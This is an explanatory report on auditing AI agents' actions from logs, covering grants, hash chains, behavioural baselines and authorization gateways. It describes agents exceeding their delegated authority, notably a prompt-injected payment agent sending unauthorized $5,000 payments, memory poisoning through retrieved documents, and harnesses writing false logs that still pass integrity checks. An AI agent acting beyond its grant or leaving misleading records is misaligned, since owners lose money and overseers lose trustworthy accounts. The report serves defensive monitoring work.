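# Detecting unauthorized actions by AI agents from their logs: baselines, deviations and integrity checks

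## What has to be shown, and from which records

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a payment service or a mail program. A person or organisation gives it authority to act, and its actions leave records. Detecting unauthorized actions from those records means showing that an agent exceeded its authority, or that the records are altered or incomplete. The methods come largely from the older fields of auditing and security. Auditors test whether the entries in a company's books correspond to real transactions and whether any transactions are missing. Security teams monitor staff accounts for departures from usual behaviour, which is called user and entity behaviour analytics. Both sets of methods need some adapting for agents, mainly because of who writes the records.

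### How an agent acts, and what it leaves behind

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle an agent follows. A user or another program makes a request. The software that runs the agent sends the language model this request, the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The model replies with text that picks a tool and fills in the details, such as a payment of $40 to a named supplier. The software carries out this action and includes the result in what it sends the model next. The cycle repeats until the model or the software ends the task.

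The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests for an action with its details. The software that carries out these requests is called the harness. It contacts the payment service, for example, and usually writes the log as well.

Telemetry means the records that a running system produces about its own activity. For an agent, these are mostly log entries, one for each tool call. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a framework for monitoring agents, gives a sample entry for a payment. The entry contains identifiers for the agent and its host system, the time in whole seconds, a sequence number, the tool name, the payment route, the recipient, the amount and currency, the duration (142 milliseconds) and the outcome ("allowed"). It does not record which permission allowed the payment or who granted that permission.

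That permission needs its own record. The delegation is what a person or organisation has authorised the agent to do, for whom, within which limits and until when. It may exist only in an email or a conversation. A grant is a recorded permission that expresses all or part of the delegation and comes from a system the agent does not control. Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf. The user signs in to an authorization server and approves the request, and the agent then receives an access token, a credential that can name both the agent and the user. Under their proposal, a user's click on "yes" in the agent's own chat window does not count as authorization until the authorization server has issued a matching grant.

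Neither proposal is a finished standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, while Sharif's draft is still an individual submission.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures protect records of this kind. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one character of the input gives entirely different digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same fingerprint. Anyone can compute a hash, however, so it doesn't show who wrote the data. A digital signature links the data to a signer, who combines them with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly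 those data. Neither tool tests whether the data were true.

### The shop's payment agent

In a constructed example, a shop owner has authorized an AI agent to pay the suppliers on a list, up to $200 a payment, through one card processor, until 31 March. The agent's log for 12 March shows 15 payment calls within 30 seconds. Each is for $5,000 to the same recipient, which had never appeared in the log before, and uses a payment route other than the card processor.

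The behaviour comes from Appendix A of Sharif's draft, which Sharif left unchanged in the August 2026 revision. In that example, an online shop's agent makes 95% of its payments by one route, in amounts around $40. It averages eight log entries a minute during business hours, and 40% of them are payments. An attacker then gives the agent a malicious instruction (prompt injection), and the burst of $5,000 payment attempts follows. Sharif's example describes a pattern of behaviour but no delegation, so the spending limit, the supplier list and the dates are added here. In the constructed case, the few earlier payments by other routes were made before the current delegation. The cause of the burst is unknown there, and the owner has only the log.

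### Five propositions

An owner who reads that log will probably conclude that the agent made $75,000 of unauthorized payments and that the log proves it. This runs together five propositions:

1. The event happened (occurrence).
2. This agent did it (attribution).
3. It lay outside the authority then in force (authority).
4. The record is unchanged since it was written (integrity).
5. The record is complete (completeness).

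Any of these propositions can hold while another fails. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders, and for several of the firm's emails, only some of the propositions hold.

A log entry is evidence that the harness wrote it, but doesn't prove that the logged action happened. To establish that, an investigator wants a record made where the action was carried out or passed on. In Zhao's case that is the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. In the shop's case it would be the payment service or the recipient's bank. A payment call is also only a request, which the service may have refused, so 15 calls need not mean 15 payments.

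Even when an action clearly happened, the records may not show who did it. Zhao's gateway shows four emails with attachments leaving from the agent's account, while the agent's log holds three. The available records don't show whether the agent sent the fourth by a path that isn't logged, the log lost the entry, or a person used the same account.

The user confirmed another of the firm's emails in the chat window, and the gateway recorded its delivery. But the firm's policy requires a grant from the authorization server for every such email, and the server's log doesn't contain one. The missing grant counts as evidence only if the log is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued it. For a further email, the firm had lost that log in a storage migration, so the lack of a grant in the surviving records doesn't establish whether the email was authorized. Dates also matter,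 because an authority can expire, or its owner can widen or withdraw it, between one action and the next.

Integrity concerns only what happens to an entry after the harness has written it. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a hash of the one before it, so a later edit breaks a link. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a harness a hash chain over its own log and made it write a false log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified all 28 times, correctly, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

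Completeness is harder to test from the log alone, because a log cannot show an event that the harness never recorded. Auditors start with outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and check that each item appears in the books. The same procedure works for an agent if someone else keeps a record of what it did. If the shop's log has gaps, the count of 15 calls is only a minimum.

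A configuration file cannot replace any of these records. Zhao's firm had allowed its agent to email any address, which shows what the agent could do in March but not what it sent.

The table below shows how the main methods bear on each proposition. A baseline is a statistical or rule-based description of how an agent normally behaves, and a deviation score is a single number for how far its behaviour departs from that baseline. An anchor is a copy of a log's latest hash, held by a party who cannot be made to change it. An independent record is written by a system that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events to find entries missing from either one. A dash means the method has no direct bearing on that proposition.

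| Method | Occurrence | Attribution | Authority | Integrity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the action with the grant | – | Shows which agent held the permission | Main test | – | – |
| Baseline and deviation score | – | Hint that someone else is using the account | A lead to follow up | – | Hint, if activity drops without a reason |
| Digital signatures | – | Show which key signed the entry | – | Main test for single entries | – |
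| Hash chain with an anchor | – | – | – | Main test for the log as a whole | Exposes entries removed after anchoring |
| Timestamps and running numbers | Cast doubt on entries with impossible times | – | Help fix which grant was in force | Hint of later insertion | Show gaps in the numbering |
| Reconciliation with an independent record | Main test | Only if that record identifies the sender | – | Exposes changes to entries that both records hold | Main test, for events the second record covers |

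For occurrence, authority and completeness, the main test needs a record from outside the harness. With agents that record is often missing.

### What is different about agents

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes that too. A language model read the frameworks and quoted a file and line for each verdict. A second vendor's model gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 and partial credit on the last. The study's human annotators checked only other properties, so the exact split should be treated with some caution, but neither model found a framework that fully met the test.

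Agents also act through people's accounts. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) reports on a white paper about this problem by the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards. According to the article, current systems cannot tell a user's actions from those an agent takes on the user's behalf, which makes forensic investigation nearly impossible. That claim is too strong when the operator gives the agent its own credential, as the white paper proposes and Kasselman and colleagues describe. The minimum audit record in their draft names the agent and the user separately.

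Zhao points out that the same minimum requires logging the action requested but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. A shop could meet the requirement by logging 15 payment requests, each with the time and the authorization decision, without recording the $5,000 or where the money was going.

Sharif estimates that agents generate events ten to a thousand times as fast as human users, but gives no measurement. The shop's burst, at one call every two seconds, is fairly slow for software, yet it would still be over before most owners had opened the log. Nobody reads every entry at such rates, so operators rely on programs that pick out unusual entries, and they may then mistake unusual entries for forbidden ones.

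### Unusual and unauthorized

Whether an action is unusual depends on what the agent has done before. Whether it is unauthorized depends on the delegation. The shop's agent could produce all four combinations:

| | Within the delegation | Outside the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | On 10 March the agent pays a listed supplier $40 through the card processor. | On 2 April it makes the same payment again, two days after the delegation ran out. |
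| **Unusual** | Before a big sale it pays 40 listed suppliers $190 each in two minutes, through the card processor. | On 12 March it makes the 15 payment calls of $5,000, provided that the log is accurate. |

An alarm that responds only to unusual behaviour would catch the burst of 12 March. It would probably also flag the payments before the sale, which the owner had allowed, and it would miss the payment of 2 April, whose amount, supplier, speed and route were all ordinary.

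Sharif's draft tends to merge the two properties. It describes a misbehaving agent as one that acts outside its intended scope, then relies on departures from the baseline and patterns of known attacks to detect it. The score for a single event combines the event rate, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and the agreement with comparable agents. None of these checks a grant, although a separate rule compares an agent's scope with that of the agent that launched it. Sharif concedes that the framework cannot detect an agent that behaves maliciously but always stays within its baseline.

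*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attack in which a document retrieved during a routine web search corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. If the agent then does something its owner never allowed, a check against the delegation can still detect that action.

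That check also has a limit, because harm can arise from a combination of actions that are each authorized, as Chu notes. Twenty-five payments of $200 to one listed supplier move as much money as a single $5,000 call, yet each is within the shop's limit. Whether the delegation covers the whole series depends on what else the owner wrote into the delegation.

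## Checking an action against the authority the agent was given

An investigator checks a logged action against the agent's delegation by looking for a grant that covers it. The log entry and the grant must both be detailed enough to compare, since an entry that reads "payment, allowed" fits almost any grant for payments.

### What the log entry has to contain

The check needs seven pieces of information: the agent and its version, the person it acted for, the tool, the arguments that determine the action's effect, a reference to the grant of authority, a correlation identifier and the time. Arguments are the details the model fills in when it calls a tool. In a payment, the recipient and the amount determine the effect, but the memo line usually doesn't. A correlation identifier is a label that each system handling a request copies into its own log so that an investigator can match the entries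 later.

The log entry for one email from Zhao's invented firm has all seven items, and the email passes the check. The entry lists version 2.4.1 of the agent, the user, the email tool, the recipient, a hash of the attachment, the grant number and the server that issued the grant, a correlation identifier, and the time. The server's log shows that the user approved the grant for the same recipient and hash at 10:02:11. The agent sent the email at 10:02:14. The mail gateway delivered it a second later and independently computed the same hash for the attachment. The matching hashes rule out that the agent swapped the file after the approval, and the grant number lets the investigator find the grant directly instead of searching the server's log for one that happens to fit.

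The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the closest thing to a common standard for such entries. Its working-group version, titled *AI Identity Management System*, appeared in September 2026. Zhao counted seven minimum audit fields in that version. The July text also lists seven, which the table compares with what the check needs.

| Needed for the check | Minimum audit fields in the July text |
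|---|---|
| Agent and version | Authenticated identifier of the agent, without a version |
| Person acted for | The user or system that delegated, when there is one |
| Tool | Tool or resource, and the action requested |
| Arguments that fix the effect | Not required |
| Grant reference | Not required, only the authorization decision |
| Correlation identifier | Required |
| Time | Required |

The draft's other two fields record the risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any withdrawal of access and its cause. The record of withdrawals is useful because a withdrawn permission no longer authorizes any action.

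Sharif's sample entry, by contrast, includes the arguments but not the person or the grant. Sharif also requires a separate signed event whenever the operator changes the agent's code or model, and an investigator could work out the version from these events. A shop that logged everything in both drafts would have most of what it needs, but not a reference to the grant.

More detailed log entries are also more sensitive. Kasselman and colleagues advise against logging whole access tokens, since a thief who finds one in a log file may be able to use it, and recommend logging an identifier or hash of the token instead. Sharif prefers hashed identifiers for people and businesses where these are enough to match records. The shop can still check a hashed recipient by hashing every supplier on its list in the same way and looking for a match.

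### The test

An action *a* is authorized if at least one grant *g* satisfies every condition in this formula:

> authorized(a) ⇔ ∃g: who(a) = who(g) ∧ tool(a) ∈ tools(g) ∧ args(a) ∈ limits(g) ∧ approved(g) < t(a) ∧ start(g) ≤ t(a) ≤ end(g) ∧ t(a) < revoked(g)

*who* means the agent and the person it acts for, and *t(a)* is the time of the action. In words, the grant names this agent and this person, includes the tool and allows these arguments. Someone authorized to approve the grant did so before the action. The action falls between the grant's start and end dates, and nobody had revoked the grant by then. If nobody ever revokes it, *revoked(g)* is infinite.

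An action must meet all the conditions of a single grant. Suppose the shop owner had issued a second grant for paying the landlord up to $5,000. A $5,000 payment to a paper supplier would still be unauthorized, because one grant permits only the recipient and the other only the amount.

The time of revocation should come from whoever revoked the grant, because other systems may learn of it late. Under Sharif's proposal, a registry publishes the revocation of an agent's key with the time from which it applies. Systems that rely on the registry may keep a local copy of its list, which should be no more than 24 hours old for critical uses or seven days old for others. A payment service using the previous day's copy could accept a call on the morning after a revocation and correctly log it as "allowed", but the call would still fail the test. Kasselman and colleagues are stricter, requiring systems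 that have received notice of a revocation to stop relying on earlier decisions and tokens. They also recommend credentials that expire quickly, which limits how long a missed notice can matter.

The formula applies to one action at a time. If the owner had also set a limit of $1,000 a month, the investigator would have to add each payment to the earlier ones made that month under the same grant. A payment missing from the log would make that total too low, so a later payment could look permitted when it wasn't.

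### The 15 payments

If the delegation described earlier is the shop owner's only grant, the test gives the following result for each payment call on 12 March.

| Condition | The grant | The logged call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The shop's payment agent | The same agent | Met |
| Tool | Payments | Payment | Met |
| Recipient | Suppliers on the list | A recipient that is not on the list | Broken |
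| Amount | Up to $200 a payment | $5,000 | Broken |
| Route | One card processor | Another payment route | Broken |
| Time | Until 31 March | 12 March | Met |
| Revocation | None | – | Met |

Each call breaks three limits, any one of which would make it unauthorized. The recipient fails because it isn't on the supplier list. Its absence from earlier log entries wouldn't show this, because the owner may have listed a supplier the agent hadn't yet paid. The speed of the burst breaks no limit, because the owner didn't restrict payments per minute.

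The result holds even if the payment service refused all 15 calls and the owner lost nothing. It does depend on there being no other grant. Somebody else at the shop might have issued one, so the investigator needs the authorization server's complete list of grants for the period, not only the grant the owner remembers.

### Why a confirmation in the chat window is not a grant

Many agents ask the user to click "yes" before a risky step. The harness logs the click, and an operator may later offer this entry as proof of approval. In Zhao's case, the entry for the confirmed email shows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account. It does not show that the user clicked "yes", because the software under examination wrote the entry. Auditors know this problem from company payments, which is why one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the company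 records the approval separately.

Zhao gives a short proof that such an entry is not enough when a policy requires a person to approve each action and its arguments. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, a person approved every email. In the other, nobody approved any, but the harness wrote the confirmations anyway. If only the harness records approvals, the records can be identical in both histories, so any method that relies on them must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. The same argument applies if an independent system recorded the approval but not the recipient, since the person may have approved an email to somebody else.

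Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent turn the click into an event at the authorization server. For example, the server can send a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses the request outside the agent's interface. They concede that the existing protocol for this doesn't fit well when confirmation is needed mid-task, and that more design work may be needed.

An investigator can check actions this way without a separate approval for each one. Zhao's policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant, and the investigator can check each email against that grant. Asking for approval of every email may work worse, because people who see the same prompt all day tend to click "yes" without reading. A grant doesn't show what the person understood either, but it does show what the authorization server recorded them as approving,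 and when.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can start other agents and give them parts of its task. For example, the shop's payment agent might start a helper that only pays for packaging. The helper gets its authority from the payment agent, which gets its own from the owner, so the investigator has to follow the chain of authority back to a person.

Sharif's draft requires the parent agent to sign a record of each delegation and forbids a child's scope from exceeding its parent's. In the notation of the test, a chain of grants g₀, g₁, …, gₙ starts with a person's grant g₀. The holder of each grant issues the next one, with limits(gᵢ₊₁) ⊆ limits(gᵢ), and every grant must be in force when the action occurs. If the owner revokes the payment agent's authority on 10 March, the helper's authority ends too, even if its own grant runs until the end of the month. In Sharif's draft,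 revoking an agent's key likewise takes effect for all its descendants.

Suppose the payment agent has a limit of $200 but gives the helper a limit of $500. A $450 payment by the helper is clearly unauthorized, but a $150 payment is harder to classify. Sharif's rule would raise an alert about the delegation itself. An investigator could still reasonably hold that the delegation was valid up to $200, which would make the $150 payment authorized. An operator should decide in advance how to treat such payments, because the records will support either reading.

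Comparing each agent's scope only with its parent's also misses violations of shared limits. If the owner allows $1,000 a month and the payment agent starts three helpers with $1,000 each, no helper exceeds its parent's limit, but together they can spend $3,000. The check has to total the spending of every agent under the original grant. To make this possible, each payment must carry a reference to the whole delegation chain or an identifier that leads to it.

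An ordinary access token typically works for many transactions, which makes it broader than any one of them needs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services exchange it for a transaction token before passing a request on internally. The issuer writes the amount and a unique transaction number into this token, and nobody can use it for a different amount. The transaction token is good evidence of the details that reached the issuer, but whether a person approved those details depends on the grant behind the token.

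### Moving the decision outside the agent's machine

The check described so far takes place after the agent has acted. A system can run much the same check before each action and record the result, so that the investigator can see what was decided at the time. If that system runs on the same machine as the agent, an attacker who takes over the agent may also be able to change the rules the system applies.

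*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine, to which the agent has no credentials. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. When the user sends the agent a message, the user's software computes a code from the key, the message's hash, the session, the time and a single-use number. The gateway checks the code and records which user is active. Every tool call must then carry the identifier of the latest verified message. Text in a document that appears to come from the owner doesn't change whose message the gateway verified last.

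The gateway then applies its rules in order. It checks whether the user's role may use the tool, and refuses any tool that the rules don't mention. It checks the arguments against lists of allowed or forbidden file paths, web addresses and recipients, and against a maximum size for written files. Finally, it counts calls against a limit for each tool. It records every decision in a hash-chained log with a reason, such as the user's role not being on the tool's list. Of the records in this section, this log comes closest to showing why a system allowed or refused a particular action. The listed rules don't include a maximum amount of money, so the shop would have to add one.

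Kodathala first tested how often models refuse attacks without the gateway. The test ran 15 models through eight scenarios adapted from published incidents, five times each. An attack counted as attempted if the model made the dangerous call in any run. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused only half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala acknowledges that it is unsurprising that the gateway blocked every dangerous call, since the rules reserved the tools for the owner and the test identified the sender as someone else. The result is mostly evidence that the gateway's decisions did not depend on which model made the call.

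A comparison on nine case studies gives better evidence of which part of the design matters. The full gateway blocked all nine attacks. A version with argument rules but no user verification blocked four, and missed the five in which an outsider posed as the owner and used a tool the owner was allowed to use. However, Kodathala wrote the reduced version to imitate a competing system and did not run that system itself.

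The most relevant test for the shop used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to divert an agent. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees, and this rule blocked all seven calls that the attackers' instructions had produced. Verifying the user did not help, because the agent was acting for the real user when it read the hidden text. The rule also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither model completed an attacker's goal even without the gateway, so on these tasks the rule did not prevent any attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

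These results come from a preprint whose sole author tested their own design. In Kodathala's trials, agents that kept their built-in tools used those and never consulted the gateway, so the gateway's log covers only the calls that passed through it. The gateway also holds the same secret key as the user, so it could have produced the user's code itself. The operator who runs the gateway can rely on its record, but an outsider who distrusts the operator would want digital signatures made with a key that only the user holds.

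### From instructions to rules

A gateway can apply only the rules that somebody has written, but people usually delegate in ordinary language. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues outline a method for turning permissions written in natural language into detailed access rules that an auditor can inspect. They also extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, to agents. In Zhao's summary, they argue that other parties need to be able to verify who authorized an agent to act. A payment service that could verify this would not have to rely on the agent's own claim.

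Translating an owner's instructions into rules can lose some of their meaning. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to translate its task into a list of permissions before requesting them, but their draft does not cover how. An owner who writes "pay our usual suppliers for the spring stock" may end up with rules that include a list of names, a limit of $200 and an end date, but omit the spring stock. An investigator should therefore ask for the original instructions as well as the rules.

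### Within the permission, against the purpose

Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay a $180 invoice from a listed paper supplier. The agent pays it, then an hour later finds an old reminder for the same invoice in the inbox and pays again. The second payment goes to a listed supplier, stays under $200, uses the card processor and falls before 31 March, so it meets every condition of the test even though the owner plainly did not want it.

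On one view, an agent's authority is whatever the recorded grant allows, so the second payment was an authorized mistake. Two investigators with the same records will reach the same answer, and a payment service can apply the rule before any money moves. Nobody has to reconstruct what the owner meant, which is hard to do fairly once the money is gone. But grants are coarse, so the owner appears to have consented to everything the grant failed to exclude.

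The other view also takes into account what the person who delegated evidently intended. The law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, has a developed version of this view. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal (the person it acts for) has communicated, that the principal wants it to act in that way. A bookkeeper who paid the same invoice twice would have no actual authority for the second payment, even if it was within the spending limit. This view can also widen authority. If the grant stops at $200 but the owner tells the agent in the chat window to pay one invoice of $230, the owner's wish is clear.

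The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the rule applies to an AI agent only by analogy. The analogy still works because a reviewer can ask what a reasonable person given the same messages would have concluded, without having to establish what the language model believed.

The two views need different records. The first needs only the grants, with their approval, expiry and revocation times, and log entries that include the arguments. The second also needs the exact wording of the instruction, any later messages from the owner, evidence that the owner sent them, and the material the agent had read by the time it acted. In the example, that material includes the reminder, which would explain the second payment. Most of these additional records exist only in the harness's log, if anywhere, although a gateway like Kodathala's would hold a verified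 copy of the owner's messages. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, describes existing audits as recording isolated events without consistently representing what the user intended. It proposes that every participant write records that carry a shared context from one system to the next.

The intention view is closer to what delegation means, since a grant may express only part of what the owner authorized, but it depends on evidence that is easier to dispute. An investigator can avoid choosing between the two views by reporting separately whether a grant covered the action and whether the action went against a documented instruction. No grant covered the 15 payments. As for instructions, sending $75,000 to an unlisted recipient looks contrary to anything the owner would want, but the payment entries alone cannot rule out that the owner asked for it.

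### Comparing the plan with the action

Many agents write a plan before they start, which seems a natural record of their purpose. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that compares the tools an agent planned to use with the calls it then made. The platform sorts the tools into those the agent planned to use and did, those it used without planning to, and those it planned to use but never did. If an agent planned only to read invoices and then made a payment, the comparison would immediately show the payment as unplanned.

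The comparison would miss the double payment, because "pay" was in the plan and the comparison covers the names of tools, not their arguments. For the same reason, it would miss the 15 payments if the agent had planned any payment that day. It would also produce false alarms when an agent switches to a second tool for a good reason, such as the first one failing. Toruk's published results measure how well models complete tasks, not how often the comparison catches a forbidden action.

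A larger difficulty is that the agent writes the plan. If an attacker's text reaches the agent before it starts planning, the plan will include the attacker's payment and the actions will match the plan. The monitoring also depends on the agent's cooperation, because software attached to the agent reports the events, and an operator can stop the agent remotely only while it stays connected to the platform.

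Both problems are smaller if a person approves the plan through the authorization server and the plan specifies recipients and amounts. The approved plan is then a grant, and the log can be compared with it using the test at the start of this section.

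## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

An analyst uses the baseline to pick out calls to check against the grants. To build it, the analyst decides whose behaviour to describe, which features to measure and over what period, then cleans the data and stores a copy that nobody changes.

Security researchers used baselines of normal behaviour to detect intrusions long before AI agents existed. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed comparing a computer system's audit records with statistical profiles of its users' normal behaviour. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied a similar idea to programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded the short sequences of requests that programs such as a mail server made to the operating system in normal use, and treated unfamiliar sequences as possible signs of an intrusion. Both approaches carry over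 to AI agents because an agent's tool calls are similar enough to those requests.

### Whose behaviour to describe

A baseline can describe one agent, one version of it, one type of task or a group of similar agents. A broader baseline draws on more data but mixes behaviours that differ for good reasons. Suppose the shop's agent pays invoices in the morning, when payments make up 80% of its log entries, and answers suppliers' questions in the afternoon, when it makes no payments. If it logs the same number of entries in each period, payments average 40% over the day. An afternoon with 40% payments would match that average, although the agent normally makes none then.

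Sharif's draft defines baselines for single agents and for peer groups, whose members share a purpose, deployment, framework or role. A recognised authority signs each group's membership list, so an agent cannot claim to belong to a group with a looser baseline. The draft doesn't require a separate baseline for each task type.

When nobody has labelled the tasks, an analyst can derive categories from the log. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that turns each step of a run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The system groups steps with similar embeddings, and a language model names each group from a small sample. Every run then becomes a sequence of categories that the analyst can count. Dar cautions that long texts are hard to group, partly because a block of code can obscure the step's purpose.

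### Which features to measure

Sharif's Internet-Draft lists seven fields for a minimal baseline record. It has a single author, is not a standard, and includes no measurements to support its choices, but it is specific enough to apply to the shop.

| Field | What it records | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Mean, standard deviation and percentiles of log entries per minute | Average of 8 in business hours |
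| Category mix | Share of entries in each category | 40% payments |
| Tool diversity | Number of different tools per unit of time | Count from the log |
| Cost per task | Distribution of computing cost | Take from the model provider's bills |
| Recipient concentration | How far payments go to a few recipients | See below |
| Peer group | Signed group memberships | None |
| Schedule | Activity by hour and weekday, where it applies | Business hours |

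The record has no fields for payment amounts, routes or the order of calls, although Sharif's example relies on the first two. It counts how many tools an agent uses but not how often it uses each one, and the draft's deviation score depends on that frequency. The draft allows extra fields, and the shop would want to add all of these, along with a count of first-time recipients.

Even a listed field can mislead if the analyst measures it badly. For recipient concentration, the draft suggests the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the recipients' shares, but it doesn't specify whether to calculate those shares from the number of payments or from dollars. If the agent makes 192 payments of $40 in one hour, spread evenly over 12 suppliers, the index is 12 × (1/12)², or 0.083, either way. When the 15 payments of 12 March are added, the index based on the number of payments falls slightly,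 to 0.077, because the payments now go to 13 recipients instead of 12. The index based on dollars rises to 0.82, because one recipient received $75,000 of the $82,680.

### Windows, cleaning and a frozen copy

Sharif requires two baselines and recommends a length for each. The short one covers a rolling 24 hours, which makes it sensitive to recent behaviour. The long one covers 90 days and serves as a reference. An analyst has to compare new behaviour with both. If the shop's log gained eight entries a minute for eight hours each weekday, it would hold about 3,800 entries in the short window and about 250,000 in the long one.

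Neither a 24-hour window nor a long one suits every agent. If the shop's agent did nothing on Sunday, its ordinary work on Monday morning looks like a sudden burst compared with the last 24 hours. Comparing Monday with earlier Mondays avoids this. A long window that starts before the current delegation includes the few payments that the agent made by other routes. Those routes then look merely uncommon, although the delegation now forbids them.

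The analyst should first remove actions that no grant covered, since a baseline that includes them treats forbidden behaviour as normal. The analyst should also remove test runs, duplicate entries and data from the period under investigation, but keep unusual entries that were legitimate. For example, the shop's 40 quick payments before a big sale belong in the baseline, because deleting them would cause a false alarm before the next sale. The analyst should record each exclusion and the reason for it, since someone may later argue that the choice of data produced the result.

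The last step is to save a fixed reference copy of the baseline. The analyst records the period, the agent's version and the exclusions, computes a hash of the whole file and gives the hash to somebody outside the team that runs the agent. Sharif's draft requires a signature when one party sends a baseline to another, but the April 2026 version doesn't specify the exact format, so two parties could compute different hashes from the same figures. Dar's system similarly prevents anyone from editing a set of categories after a user publishes it, and any change creates a new version.

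### Behaviour the agent has never shown

Suppose the shop's agent has 11 tools available and made 200 calls in the window, none of them to the refund tool. The observed frequency of refunds is zero, which would make a first refund impossible when it is only rare. A zero also breaks any score that multiplies probabilities or takes their logarithms. Add-one smoothing solves this by counting every tool once more than the agent used it:

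> p(tool) = (n + 1) / (N + K)

Here *n* is the number of calls to that tool, *N* the total number of calls and *K* the number of available tools. The refund tool's estimated probability is (0 + 1) / (200 + 11) = 1/211, or 0.47%. For a tool with 120 calls, the estimate drops from 60% to 57.3%, and the probabilities still add up to 100%.

The 0.47% depends partly on the convention of adding one, since adding one half would give 0.24%. It depends even more on the amount of data. The same unused tool would get 3.2% after 20 calls and 0.005% after 20,000.

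The formula also needs a fixed list of possibilities. The shop can list its tools in advance, but a new supplier can appear on any day. A common alternative is the Good–Turing estimate, which sets the probability that the next observation will be new to the share of past observations whose value appeared exactly once. If six recipients each appeared once among 200 payments, the chance that the next payment goes to a new recipient is about 3%, so a first-time recipient would be only mildly unusual.

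Detectors that learn from examples need a similar precaution. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on synthetic agent runs that used 103 tools, then hid tool names during testing. When every name was hidden, one neural network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, because its training had never included an unknown tool. They then trained another copy with a fifth of the tool names replaced at random by an "unknown" marker. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, although, like the first network, it became worse at telling attacks from normal runs. A baseline of normal behaviour does not need the labelled attacks these networks learned from, but its designer also has to decide in advance how to treat a new tool.

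### Structure instead of frequencies

Frequencies don't show how one action leads to another. An agent that normally reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and then pays could make the usual number of payments without reading any invoices. A structural baseline describes which steps follow which, and under what conditions.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, build such a baseline from the log of a gateway that sees each tool call, its input and its output. They do not need the agent's instructions or reasoning. One of their two test agents reads a patient's symptoms, looks up the matching hospital departments and fetches a checklist from each. The method has four steps:

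1. It collects normal runs. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might produce the sequence symptom keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry. Another run might visit the two departments in the opposite order.
2. It assigns each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears, and adjusts the levels until they agree across all runs. Orthopaedics and psychiatry end up on the same level, because either can come first.
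3. It splits each run into units that pass through the levels in order. The example gives one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.
4. A language model extracts a rule from each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges rules that share the same sequence of tools. A second case with arm pain widens the rule to "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

To check a new run, the system splits it into units and flags any it has not seen before. If the structure is familiar, a language model compares the conditions with the rules. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second.

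Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path, because a user asked for something outside the agent's purpose or a tool's reply contained a planted instruction. The other half followed a familiar path but made the wrong connection, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

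With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchasing runs. Without the baseline, the same model caught 233 and 227. The system's F1 scores with the baseline, which combine the share of abnormal runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct, were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The paper's introduction gives the higher score for purchasing, but its detailed results show the reverse. The reported precision implies about 10 false alarms among 300 normal clinic runs and 21 among 300 normal purchasing runs.

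Most of the benefit came from splitting runs into units. The F1 score on the clinic runs fell to 0.756 without that step, compared with 0.908 without the behavioural rules. The second check depended heavily on the model. All five models caught every unfamiliar path in the purchasing test, but the smallest, Gemma-3-27B, caught only 64 of the 150 wrong connections, while DeepSeek-V3 caught 130.

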